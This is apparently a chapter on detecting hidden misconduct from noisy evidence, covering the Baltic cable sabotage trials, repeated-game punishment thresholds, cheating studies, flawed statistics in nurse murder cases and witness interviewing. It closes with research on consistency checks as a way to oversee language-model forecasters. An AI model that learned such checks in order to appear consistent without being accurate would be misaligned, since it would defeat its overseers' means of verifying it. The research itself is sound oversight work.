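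A defender could avoid this by committing in advance to retaliate at 75%. Baliga and colleagues find that the ability to commit improves deterrence, but that the defender should not always promise more retaliation after every signal. If the evidence would point to North just as often whether or not North attacked, retaliating gives North no reason to hold back. For similar reasons, it is better to miss an attack than to blame the wrong country. These results come from a model in which everyone knows how aggressive the others are likely to be, which real governments often don't.

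### Broken cables in the Baltic

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that undersea cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, mostly from accidents with fishing gear and anchors. If breaks are independent, a yearly total of around 175 has a standard deviation of about 13 by chance, so five deliberate breaks would not stand out in the yearly count. But to assess the recent cases in the Baltic Sea, a monitor needs the rate of accidents in which a ship drags its anchor for hours across several cables, which is much lower.

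On 25 December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged oil tanker, dragged its anchor for about 90 km and damaged five undersea cables off Finland. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that Finnish authorities contacted the ship after the first break, but the crew gave false information about the anchors and sailed on, and the ship damaged the other four cables.

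Prosecutors alleged that the captain and two officers knew the anchor equipment was in poor condition and wilfully neglected their duties, according to the Helsinki District Court's press release, *Käräjäoikeuden ratkaisu Eagle S -alukseen liittyvässä rikosasiassa* (2025). The release states that nobody alleged they had damaged the cables on purpose. Prosecutors therefore had to show what the officers knew and failed to do, which is easier than showing that they wanted to break the cables.

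They also had to show that a Finnish court could hear the case, because the damage happened outside Finland's territorial waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the crew's home countries can prosecute a crew over an "incident of navigation". The District Court ruled in October 2025 that breaking the cables was such an incident, and dismissed the charges and the claims for damages. Because the damage looked like an accident, the officers avoided a trial that might have examined whether it was one. Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, quotes the maritime lawyer Henrik Ringbom's warning that ships whose flag states do not care could keep breaking cables without consequences.

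The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision in August 2026. Martin reports that the court accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident at first, but not that the next three hours were an accident, because by then the crew had told the authorities by radio that both anchors were up and secured. Failing to notice a fallen anchor is much easier to explain than giving a false answer when asked about the anchors and then continuing to sail.

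The evidence in the *Fitburg* case was stronger. On 31 December 2025, this cargo ship dragged an anchor chain and the shank of an anchor for about 130 km on its way from St Petersburg to Israel. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the chain and shank passed over nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the cables. The Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's lock worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left port. The drag marks on the seabed led back to the edge of Russian waters. The ship kept going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first contacted it.

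The court inferred that the captain and the boatswain (the crew member responsible for the anchor) must have known the anchor was down, though the prosecution did not claim that the captain had ordered anyone to lower it or that the boatswain had helped. The court went further than the *Eagle S* prosecutors had and found that the act was meant to cause as much damage to society as possible. On 5 November 2026 it sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. According to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026), both deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction.

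There is a good case that most of the Baltic breaks were accidents. The sea is busy, and many of the suspect ships belong to Russia's "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 ageing vessels, which export sanctioned goods under flags of convenience. Old ships with poor equipment and inattentive crews will drop anchors by mistake. In early 2025, the anchor of the *Vezhen* broke a cable between Sweden and Latvia. Swedish prosecutors concluded that this was an accident caused by a combination of weather, equipment problems and the crew's conduct, and released the ship (Savenko, 2026, *Приговор по делу Fitburg*).

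Even the lie from the *Eagle S* is only weak evidence of sabotage rather than misconduct, because a crew that has carelessly broken an expensive cable also has a reason to lie. A working lock on the *Fitburg* rules out one kind of equipment failure, but a sailor could have forgotten to use it. Dragging an anchor is also a risky way to attack a cable. Armed Finnish units boarded the *Eagle S* from helicopters soon after the breaks, and the owners of a damaged power cable are now seeking about €105 million from its officers. Martin reports that officials in several countries around the North and Baltic seas were increasingly confident that the incidents were accidental and that the Kremlin had not ordered them.

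One argument for sabotage is that someone who wanted to damage cables and deny it would choose a method that looks like an accident. An ageing, badly maintained fleet would be ideal for this, so the poor condition of the ships fits both sabotage and accident. The damage can also be large enough to make sabotage worthwhile. Estlink 2, the power cable that the *Eagle S* cut, was out of service for about six months.

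A forgotten lock might explain why the *Fitburg*'s anchor was down, but not why the ship kept dragging it for two hours after the Finnish authorities had made contact. The officials' confidence, which Martin reported, also predates the court's findings on the *Fitburg*. And there is evidence that Russia has prepared to attack cables. *NATO Allies Foil Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026) reports that NATO countries caught Russian submarines training with a secret weapon near Svalbard, in the Arctic, in the spring of 2026. That makes a Russian campaign in the Baltic more plausible, though a navy that can cut cables from a submarine has less need of cargo ships.

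An accident best explains the *Vezhen* case. The *Eagle S* most likely had an accident that its crew then knowingly made worse. In the *Fitburg* case, a court has found deliberate sabotage, on evidence that is hard to explain by carelessness alone. But proof of the crew's intent does not show who, if anyone, gave them orders. Savenko points out that the court's public statement does not link Russian state bodies to the damage, and that neither the captain's nationality nor the port of departure can establish such a link.

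All the Finnish proceedings were still open in early December 2026. The *Fitburg*'s captain had announced an appeal. The Court of Appeal had sent the *Eagle S* case back to the District Court for trial, but the three officers had left Finland. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported in late October that the Supreme Court had received a request for leave to appeal against the Court of Appeal's ruling.

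## Judging a long record

The Finnish courts had to judge each crew on one voyage. A tax authority deals with the same taxpayer every year, so it can overlook one omission and wait to see how many more follow. Rubinstein proved that, under some strong assumptions, waiting can solve the problem that honest and dishonest omissions look alike.

### A single encounter

In the model, a citizen decides whether to commit an offence that benefits the citizen and harms society. A citizen who decides against it may still commit it by accident, with probability $\alpha$. Society always learns whether the offence happened but never whether the citizen meant it, and it announces beforehand whether it will punish. These are the values that each side puts on the possible outcomes:

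| What happens | Value to society | Value to the citizen |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | 4 | 3 |
| Accident, no punishment | 3 | 4 |
| Accident, punishment | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate offence, no punishment | 2 | 4 |
| Deliberate offence, punishment | between 1 and 3 | 2 |

In notes on the model, the economist Eric Rasmusen (2001) points out that an unpunished accident is worth as much to the citizen as an unpunished crime. That makes sense for underpaid tax, but it would not fit someone whom society accuses of an act that never took place.

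Suppose the accident rate is 5%. If society never punishes, offending is worth 4 to the citizen and behaving well is worth 3.05 on average, so the citizen offends and society gets 2. If society punishes every offence, offending is worth 2 and behaving well is worth 2.9, so the citizen behaves and society gets 3.85. Society does better with strict liability, but everyone it punishes is innocent, because the policy deters all deliberate offences.

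Both sides would be better off if society were lenient and the citizen behaved anyway, with society getting 3.95 and the citizen 3.05. A single encounter cannot produce this result, because a citizen who is sure of leniency will offend. A society that hated punishing the innocent much more than this one does would stop punishing and tolerate the offences. With these values, strictness also fails to deter if accidents happen more than half the time, because well-behaved citizens are then punished so often that they may as well offend.

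### A margin that shrinks

Now suppose that the two sides meet again and again, and society keeps a record. Under Rubinstein's policy, society punishes an offence only if the citizen's past offences make up more than a share $\alpha+\alpha_t$ of the $t$ periods so far, where

$$\alpha_t=\sqrt{\frac{2k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln\ln t}{t}}$$

and $k$ is any number above 1. The table shows the threshold for an accident rate of 5% and a $k$ of 1.1.

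| Periods so far | Accidents expected | Threshold | Offences above the expected number | Threshold as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 64 | 14 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 548 | 48 | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,524 | 524 | 5.05% |

The tolerated rate approaches 5% while the tolerated number of extra offences keeps growing, because of how random accidents add up. After 100 periods, the number of accidents typically differs from 5 by about 2. After 10,000 periods, it typically differs from 500 by about 22, which is a larger number but a much smaller share of the total. The margin has to allow for this variation and a little more, because an honest citizen who keeps playing will occasionally have an unusually bad run. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact extra amount, which is where the $\ln\ln t$ comes from. If $k$ is above 1, then with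 probability 1 an honest citizen's record will eventually stay below the threshold, so society punishes that citizen only a finite number of times.

A dishonest citizen can exploit the margin, but gains less and less from it as the record grows. Someone with an average number of accidents could commit about 48 deliberate offences over 10,000 periods without crossing the threshold, or roughly one every 200. Over a million periods the limit is 524, or about one every 1,900. If the citizen exceeds the limit, society becomes strict, and behaving well is then the better choice. If the offence rate later drops below the threshold, society becomes lenient again. Rubinstein proves that no strategy gives the citizen a better long-run average than always behaving well. Society also gets its ideal long-run average of 3.95, which it could not reach in a single encounter.

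A fixed margin would not work. Suppose society always tolerated any rate up to 7%. A citizen could then offend deliberately in about 1 period in 100, bringing the total rate to about 6%, and would hardly ever face punishment. Over a million periods, that adds up to about 10,000 deliberate offences. Under the shrinking margin, the same citizen would typically cross the threshold after about 2,100 periods.

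Having no margin also fails, because an honest citizen's accident rate is above 5% about half the time by chance, so society would go on punishing honest people forever. The same happens if the margin shrinks too fast, which it does when $k$ is below 1. A margin that shrinks more slowly than Rubinstein's still works, as long as it eventually reaches zero, but it allows more deliberate offences in the meantime.

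### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares long-run averages over an endless series of encounters, so what happens in the first million periods doesn't affect it. A taxpayer who files once a year for 40 years never reaches the long run. After 40 returns the threshold is 4.3 omissions, so someone with four on record could omit income a fifth time without punishment.

Early mistakes also affect honest people. About 6% of them will have nine or more accidents in their first 100 periods, which puts them over the threshold. In a town of 10,000 honest taxpayers, the authority would punish about 630 for their next accident, so "a finite number of times" can still be a lot. Society could reduce the number by punishing nobody in the early periods. The theorem would still hold, but dishonest citizens would also go unpunished during those periods.

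Patience matters for the same reason. A citizen who cares only about the next year, or plans to emigrate, can use up the whole margin at once and leave before the record counts. The policy also ignores the size of offences, so an agent with a clean record could commit a catastrophic one and stay within the margin, much like the mimic fund manager who has ten good years and then loses everything. Rubinstein limits the argument to offences that people might commit periodically, and accepts that for a crime like murder the law must either risk convicting the innocent or weaken deterrence.

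The policy also requires society to know the accident rate. Suppose society believes the rate is 5% when it is 6%. The margin falls below one percentage point after about 2,100 periods, and from then on a typical honest citizen is over the threshold and faces punishment for most accidents. If the true rate is 4%, dishonest citizens can get away with about one extra offence in every 100 periods indefinitely. A long record makes this error more harmful, because society becomes more confident in a comparison with the wrong number.

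Society doesn't have to discover every offence, though. If it discovers a known share $\beta$, it can compare the rate of discovered offences with $\alpha\beta$ instead of $\alpha$. For example, with a 5% accident rate and a 50% chance of discovery, an honest record should settle at 2.5%.

Carrying out the policy is also awkward. If it works, everyone behaves well, so anyone over the threshold has had bad luck. Society would rather let that person off, but if it always did so, the threat of punishment would disappear.

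### Transplant centres

Agents can sometimes change their own accident rate by choosing which cases to take. From 2007 to 2019, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, flagged transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its Medicare contract. According to Akin and Heumann's *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*, outcomes at kidney centres improved, especially at those that had been doing badly. But centres that expected sanctions also took high-risk patients off their waiting lists and turned down high-risk kidneys. The agency ended the system in 2019 because of these effects, the cost, and the lack of feedback that centres could act on.

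Suppose a transplant centre has 100 patients, of whom 80 have a 95% chance of surviving and 20 have a 70% chance. Its expected survival rate is 90%. If the threshold is 92%, the centre may be tempted to drop ten of the high-risk patients, which would raise the expected rate to 92.2% without improving anyone's care. In Akin and Heumann's model, a centre that performs no transplants has a perfect record.

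A transplant centre's survival rate does not include the patients it drops from its waiting list. Kidney patients can live on dialysis, so researchers have been able to document what happened to those who were dropped, whereas a liver patient who loses a place on the list usually dies soon afterwards. A regulator can reduce the temptation to drop high-risk patients by adjusting for each patient's risk, but it can adjust only for risks it can measure. If surgeons can see that a patient is frail and the regulator's data do not include frailty, dropping that patient still improves the centre's record.

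Fixed thresholds also treat small and large centres differently. Suppose a centre's true survival rate is 95% and the threshold is 92%. With 50 transplants, it has about a 10% chance of falling below the threshold through bad luck. With 500, the chance is well under 1%. A margin that narrowed as the number of cases grew, like Rubinstein's, would be fairer to the small centre, but neither rule prevents centres from choosing their patients.

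Akin and Heumann work out the best policy for flagging transplant centres when the regulator sees only average survival. Centres differ in ways the regulator can't observe, such as their access to good surgeons, and they can improve their results by investing or by dropping patients. Flagging harms patients as well as the centre, since flagged centres often perform fewer transplants.

The best policy never flags a centre that is good enough, even though such centres then invest less than they should. To make them invest more, the regulator would have to flag them if they settled for slightly lower survival, and it would then have to flag all the weaker centres more often too. Weaker centres face a target that is too demanding for them and drop too many patients. Both problems remain under the best possible policy, so centres' gaming of the real system does not by itself show that the regulator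 chose the wrong threshold.

### What a group can reveal

A monitor that sees each person only once cannot build individual records, but it can pool the results of many people. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked participants to roll a die and report the number. They paid participants the reported number in Swiss francs, except for a six, which earned nothing. Nobody else saw the roll, so participants could lie without risk of exposure.

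If everyone had told the truth, about 16.7% of participants would have reported each number. Of the 389 people in the main version, 35% reported a five, 27% a four and only 6% a six. In a group this size, luck typically moves the share of fives by about two percentage points, so an excess of 18 points leaves no real doubt that some people lied.

The experimenters could also estimate how many people lied. About 16.7% of the group should have rolled a five. If they all reported it, about half of the reported fives were false, but there was no way to tell which ones. Only 6.4% reported a six when about 16.7% must have rolled one, which suggests that about 39% of people were honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 20% lied as much as they could. The extra fours came from people who lied without claiming the maximum, perhaps because a four looks less suspicious. Their caution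 would have helped if anyone had been judging individual reports, but it did not hide the lying in the group as a whole.

The method works so well because everybody knows how a fair die behaves. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) had no such benchmark when they looked for Chicago public school teachers who had tampered with pupils' answers in standardised tests. They combined two signs of cheating.

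The first sign was a class whose scores rose sharply in one year and fell back the next. A good teacher can also produce a sharp rise, but pupils who have learned something should keep most of the gain. The second sign was an unusual pattern in the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same answers to several consecutive questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher with only a few minutes to alter a stack of answer sheets may well fill in the same block of answers on each one.

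Each sign can have an innocent cause, as when a whole class gives the same wrong answer because the teacher taught it wrongly. But there is little reason for the innocent causes to occur together. In an invented example, strange answer patterns appear in 5% of classrooms with ordinary scores and in 20% of those with suspicious ones. Of 1,000 classrooms with suspicious scores, 200 would have strange answers, but innocent causes would explain only about 50 of them. The monitor could conclude that about 150 teachers had cheated, although each of the 200 would still have a 25% chance of being innocent.

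Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure may be higher, because their method would miss cheating that leaves no pattern, such as allowing extra time. Cheating became more common when incentives to raise scores increased.

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) describes how the school system then used the method to choose classrooms for a retest under closer supervision. On average, scores in the suspected classrooms fell by more than a full school year's worth of progress, while scores in the comparison classrooms changed little. The retest was valuable because it produced new data, so the monitor did not have to rely on the unusual results that had raised the suspicion.

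### Deaths on a ward

Investigators have used similar reasoning about nurses whose patients die unusually often, with much worse results, partly because hospitals have nothing like a fair die to compare a nurse with. In a 2022 report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green and colleagues describe the trial of an American nurse called Bolding. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, and no other nurse's total in a comparable period had exceeded five. An epidemiologist testified that the chance of this was about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her in 1988, ruling that the prosecution had at most placed her at the scene.

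If the calculation was right, it ruled out luck, but murder was not the only explanation left. A nurse may have sicker patients or work at a more dangerous time of day, and a tiny probability of luck makes these explanations more plausible, as well as murder.

The number itself can also be wrong. The figure of 1 in 342 million at Lucia de Berk's trial came from multiplying three *p-values*, one for each hospital where she had worked. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Multiplying them makes almost anyone look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary record at 20 hospitals and a p-value of 0.5 at each would get a figure of about 1 in a million. To combine p-values correctly, a statistician has to calculate how often chance alone would produce a product as small as the one observed. Three p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.125,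 and chance produces a product at least that small about 66% of the time.

#### Multiple comparisons

Even a correct probability is misleading unless the monitor accounts for how many people it could have suspected. A later estimate put the chance of an innocent nurse having a record as bad as de Berk's at 1 in 25, so a hospital with 100 innocent nurses should expect about four such records.

Green and colleagues illustrate the point with 1,000 events that happen at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more of them is below 1%, but the chance that some day does is over 93%. They also mention a California couple who won two lotteries on the same day, which had about a 1 in 26 trillion chance by one estimate. Few people concluded that the lotteries were fixed, because everyone knows that many people buy tickets. Millions of nurses and doctors also work with dying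 patients, but the comparison with a lottery is less obvious when one of them is on trial.

A hospital that checks 1,000 nurses can allow for this by demanding much stronger evidence against each. If it accepts a 5% chance of accusing anyone falsely, it should flag a nurse only for a record that has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of arising by luck. This adjustment is harder to make when suspicion starts with a rumour on a ward, because nobody knows how many other nurses would have attracted attention if their patients had died instead.

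#### Changing patient risk

Rubinstein assumes that society knows the accident rate, which never changes. On a hospital ward, however, the rate varies by the hour. Green and colleagues cite an analysis of one hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when full-time nurses were most likely to be at work.

Suppose that a ward has one death in every 10 morning shifts and one in every 40 other shifts. A nurse who works 160 mornings and 40 other shifts will see about 17 deaths, while a colleague who works 40 mornings and 160 other shifts will see about 8. The first nurse sees about twice as many deaths even though both give the same quality of care. In a worked example by Green and colleagues, a nurse's record has a p-value of 0.017 if the analyst ignores the time of day, which is conventionally statistically significant. Allowing for the time of day raises the p-value to 0.378, which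 is not significant.

The risk of death on a ward can also change over months. Lucia de Berk was an excellent nurse who quickly qualified for harder work. Deaths on her ward increased at about the time she was promoted, but managers also decided at about that time to move babies with genetic birth defects there from intensive care. In another case in the report, an apparent rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward began on the day the hospital's milk formula supplier changed. Conscientious nurses may also arrive early, leave late and notice deaths sooner, so more deaths fall within their recorded shifts.

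The accused may be no more able than anyone else to find such an explanation. When the judges asked de Berk whether she could explain the deaths, she could not. Independent experts who examined the case after her conviction found several possible causes.

#### Choosing which deaths to count

The most damaging error can happen before any calculation, when someone classifies each death as natural or suspicious. Many deaths are not clearly either, and the person classifying them may know which nurse was on duty. In de Berk's case, hospital officials announced that one child's death was completely unexpected and then identified eight other deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious.

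As an extreme example, suppose 60 patients on a ward collapse and an innocent nurse, who works 40% of the shifts, is present for 24 of the collapses. If investigators call those 24 suspicious and the other 36 natural, the nurse will have been present at every suspicious collapse. The chance that a nurse who works 40% of shifts would be present at all of 24 collapses is about 1 in 3.6 billion, but here the investigators produced the pattern by how they classified the collapses.

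A small bias in judging which deaths are suspicious can make an increase look much larger. In another of Green and colleagues' examples, deaths on a ward double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. A fair investigator who finds 10% of deaths suspicious will count 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 afterwards. An investigator who suspects the nurse, and so calls 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones suspicious, will count 5 and 30, a sixfold increase instead of a twofold one.

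Medical training does not remove this kind of bias. In an experiment the report describes, Dror and colleagues gave forensic pathologists the same autopsy findings for a dead child but varied the background details. The pathologists were more likely to choose homicide over accident if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some commentators replied that pathologists ought to consider such details. But even if the commentators are right, a court that hears about the boyfriend separately will count the same information twice.

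Juries do not always hear these criticisms. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) discusses de Berk alongside Ben Geen, an English nurse arrested in 2004 and sentenced to life in prison. A statistical expert and a medical expert had written opinions that the investigation of Geen was biased. According to Green and colleagues, the judge considered this mere common sense and did not let the experts present their opinions to the jury.

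### The Letby case

Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. At her trial, prosecutors used a chart that marked her as on duty for every suspicious event it listed. The statistician John O'Quigley, quoted in the law magazine The Justice Gap, objects that the chart shows only that when the suspected nurse was on duty, "she was on duty". The magazine also reports that Phil Hammond, a doctor who writes for Private Eye, found at least 35 other deaths or collapses that he thought belonged in the chart, and noted that 10 babies had died when Letby was not on duty.

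These omissions greatly weaken the chart as statistical evidence, but how much they matter depends on why the events were left out. The remaining pattern would still be striking if doctors who knew nothing about the shift rota had found natural causes for all of them, but it would mean very little if equally puzzling collapses were left out because Letby was at home. A bad chart does not establish that she is innocent, since the prosecution also relied on medical evidence about individual babies. De Berk's prosecutors also had medical evidence, but it turned out to be weak.

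The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, is now reviewing her convictions. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reported in early December 2026 that the commission had directed the Metropolitan Police in July to make enquiries about one aspect of the original investigation. The police opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Officers are reportedly looking at an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence at the trial.

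IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November. Their grounds were reported concerns about clinical safety involving a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence. Neither this request nor the police enquiry is about the chart.

A public inquiry found in September 2026 a "complete failure" at the hospital to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry was set up to examine the circumstances of the murders, so its findings are not independent evidence that Letby committed them. As of early December her convictions stand, and the commission has not announced whether it will refer them to the Court of Appeal.

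### From an alert to an investigation

Hospitals should still count deaths. Green and colleagues cite work by the statistician David Spiegelhalter and others suggesting that routine monitoring would have raised the alarm about Harold Shipman years earlier. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* also defends monitoring systems as a way to detect anomalies early and inform later investigations.

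Such a system has some of the advantages of Rubinstein's policy. The hospital sets the threshold before it knows whose record will cross it, applies the same rule to everyone, and can allow for the number of people it monitors. The consequences of crossing the threshold can be much milder than in his model. If an alert leads only to a review of patients' notes, the hospital can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. It can also supervise the ward more closely, check staffing and test the milk formula before it knows the cause.

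The review that follows needs evidence other than the cluster that triggered it. Green and colleagues recommend that one lead investigator know all the facts of the case while the specialists see only what they need. A toxicologist can test a blood sample without knowing whether the suspect had access to the patient. A pathologist can classify deaths from the suspect's shifts and other people's, and learn who was on duty only after recording their conclusions. Experts from outside the hospital should draw up the list of possible causes, because managers might rather blame one bad nurse than their own staffing decisions. A careful search that finds no falsified records, no motive and no sign of poison where a murderer would probably have left some is evidence of innocence.

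Forensic pathologists in the United States have strongly opposed working blind. They argue that any detail of a case may be medically relevant and that only a pathologist can judge which ones are. Green and colleagues accept that pathologists normally use all available information when they fill in a death certificate, but want a different procedure when the results will be evidence against a particular person. A pathologist could still receive the full file later and explain any change of mind, and the court could then see which conclusions depended on knowing who the suspect was.

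## Consistency checks on answers and errors

Separating a pathologist from the rest of a murder inquiry prevents other people's suspicions from influencing the findings. Questioning witnesses separately can expose a story they made up together.

The biblical story of Susanna, told in the US Catholic bishops' translation of *Daniel, Chapter 13*, is an early example. Two elders in Babylon threaten to accuse Susanna of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses, and they testify that they saw her with a young man in her husband's garden. The assembly believes them because they are elders and judges, and condemns her to death. Daniel objects that nobody has investigated. He separates the elders and asks each one under which tree he saw the couple. One says a mastic tree and the other an oak. The translators' note adds that a mastic is small and an oak majestic, so honest witnesses would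 be unlikely to confuse them. The assembly frees Susanna and puts the elders to death.

The elders had agreed on the main story but not on the tree. Two people who had really seen the couple would probably have named the same tree without planning to, because both would have remembered it. A false account has to satisfy every relation that a true account satisfies automatically, and the liar doesn't know which ones the monitor will check. Each elder also had to answer without knowing what the other had said. Bob had a similar problem in Rahman's example, where he could not imitate proper work without knowing what Ann had chosen.

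Suppose, using invented numbers, that two honest witnesses name the same tree 90% of the time, while two liars who have not discussed it pick at random from five kinds and so match 20% of the time. A mismatch is then eight times as likely from liars as from honest witnesses (80% versus 10%). With three independent questions like this, liars would disagree on at least two about 90% of the time, and honest witnesses about 3% of the time. But if the liars had agreed on all their answers beforehand, they would always match, so their agreement would not be evidence of honesty.

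Even a clear contradiction shows only that at least one witness is wrong. The impossible total of 23 in the computer network has the same limit. Daniel's procedure is a poor model because he calls the first elder a liar before the second has answered.

### Questions that liars do not expect

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviews an experiment that resembles Daniel's method. Pairs told interviewers, who questioned each person separately, that they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. Lying pairs agreed as much as honest pairs on general questions, such as what they had done there, but less on questions they had not expected, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door. The answers to the unexpected questions were enough to classify 60% to 80% of truth-tellers and liars correctly, compared with 50%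 by guessing.

The researchers made these comparisons afterwards, with both people's answers in front of them. An interviewer who must judge one person on the spot has a harder job. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested this with 120 students. Half planned and ran an errand to collect box files from another campus building. The other half only read the instructions and had five minutes to prepare a story. Ten trained interviewers then questioned 12 students each and judged who was lying.

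| Type of question in the second half of the interview | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Unexpected, about planning the errand | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Overall, the interviewers were right 54% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. With expected questions, they mostly believed the interviewee. Questions about places and times look more useful, since interviewers were right in 65% of the 40 interviews that used them. But that result is compatible with both guessing and a true accuracy of nearly 80%, so the experiment was too small to show whether these questions help.

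Other results suggest that unexpected questions do produce useful evidence, but that interviewers struggle to use it. A meta-analysis by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, which Parkhouse and Ormerod discuss, found that methods that make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, were 71% accurate, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Timothy Levine and colleagues objected that this average combined statistical analysis of the interviews, which classified 78% correctly, with human judgments, which were correct only 62% of the time. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's second experiment, people who read transcripts also did better when the questions had been unexpected. An investigator with time to compare written answers should therefore get more out of Daniel's method than one relying on an impression.

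### Holding back evidence

A monitor who has only one suspect can compare the suspect's story with other evidence. This works better if the suspect tells the story before learning what the evidence is, because a guilty person who knows the evidence can make up a story that fits it. Suppose the police have a recording of a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at a railway station. If they show it first, the suspect can invent an innocent reason for collecting the package. If they first ask what the suspect did that day, a guilty suspect may leave out the station or deny having been there, while an innocent one has no reason to.

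*Verbal Lie Detection* describes a gradual version of the method. The interviewer first mentions vague information that the suspect recently visited the station, and later reveals that a camera recorded the package being collected, giving the place, date and time. At each step, a guilty suspect has to decide how much to admit without knowing what evidence comes next, and may have to change the story more than once.

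In an experiment with 82 police trainees, those taught to use evidence strategically judged about 85% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those without the training. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually instead of early. But the review warns that the small studies behind some of these results may have exaggerated the effects.

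Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, are sceptical of most lie detection but consider late disclosure the most promising method that people can use. They contrast it with methods that look for differences in how liars and truth-tellers talk, which can be real but of little use in a single case. One popular method scores statements for features such as unusual details. By the estimate they cite, setting it to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies. Late disclosure can give the police much more definite evidence, such as a suspect's denial that he visited a station where a camera recorded him.

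But late disclosure works only when the police already have good independent evidence. If the person in the recording is someone else, an innocent suspect who truthfully denies having been at the station will also contradict the evidence. Innocent participants in the experiments sometimes contradicted the evidence too. Brennen and Magnussen recommend treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

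### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will become law and a 50% chance that it won't. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the monitor can tell this without knowing anything about the bill. The monitor can use a bet to measure the inconsistency. The forecaster should be willing to pay £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if the bill becomes law, and £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost £1.10 together and exactly one of them pays out, so whoever sells them to the forecaster makes a guaranteed profit of £0.10. Economists call this *arbitrage*. If the forecasts had added up to 90%, someone could have made the same profit by buying both tickets from the forecaster.

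Forecasts of 80% and 20% offer no certain profit, because the two tickets together cost exactly £1. This holds whether the bill's true chance of passing is 80% or 8%.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in 2023 that people could use consistency checks on AI systems whose answers they cannot verify. For example, someone who can't tell which side is winning a chess game can still object if a program changes its verdict when the two sides swap colours. On forecasting questions, OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent forecasts even for an event and its opposite.

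In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) then investigated whether consistent AI forecasters are also accurate. If they are, a monitor could assess forecasts about 2028 immediately instead of waiting for the outcomes. The researchers tested forecasters built from eight language models on ten types of check. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and concerned events that had already happened but were too recent to be in the models' training data.

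They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a simulated market. For a forecast $p$ of an event and a forecast $q$ of its opposite, this is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

If $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, the expression in brackets is also 1 and $V$ is zero. For forecasts of 60% and 50%, $V$ is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 percentage points, but their $V$ is about 0.057. It is higher because 89% means odds of about 8 to 1 on the event, while a 1% chance of its opposite means odds of 99 to 1.

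The next table shows how strongly inconsistency on some of the checks correlated with the forecasters' errors, which Paleka and colleagues measured by the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and a negative correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
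|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
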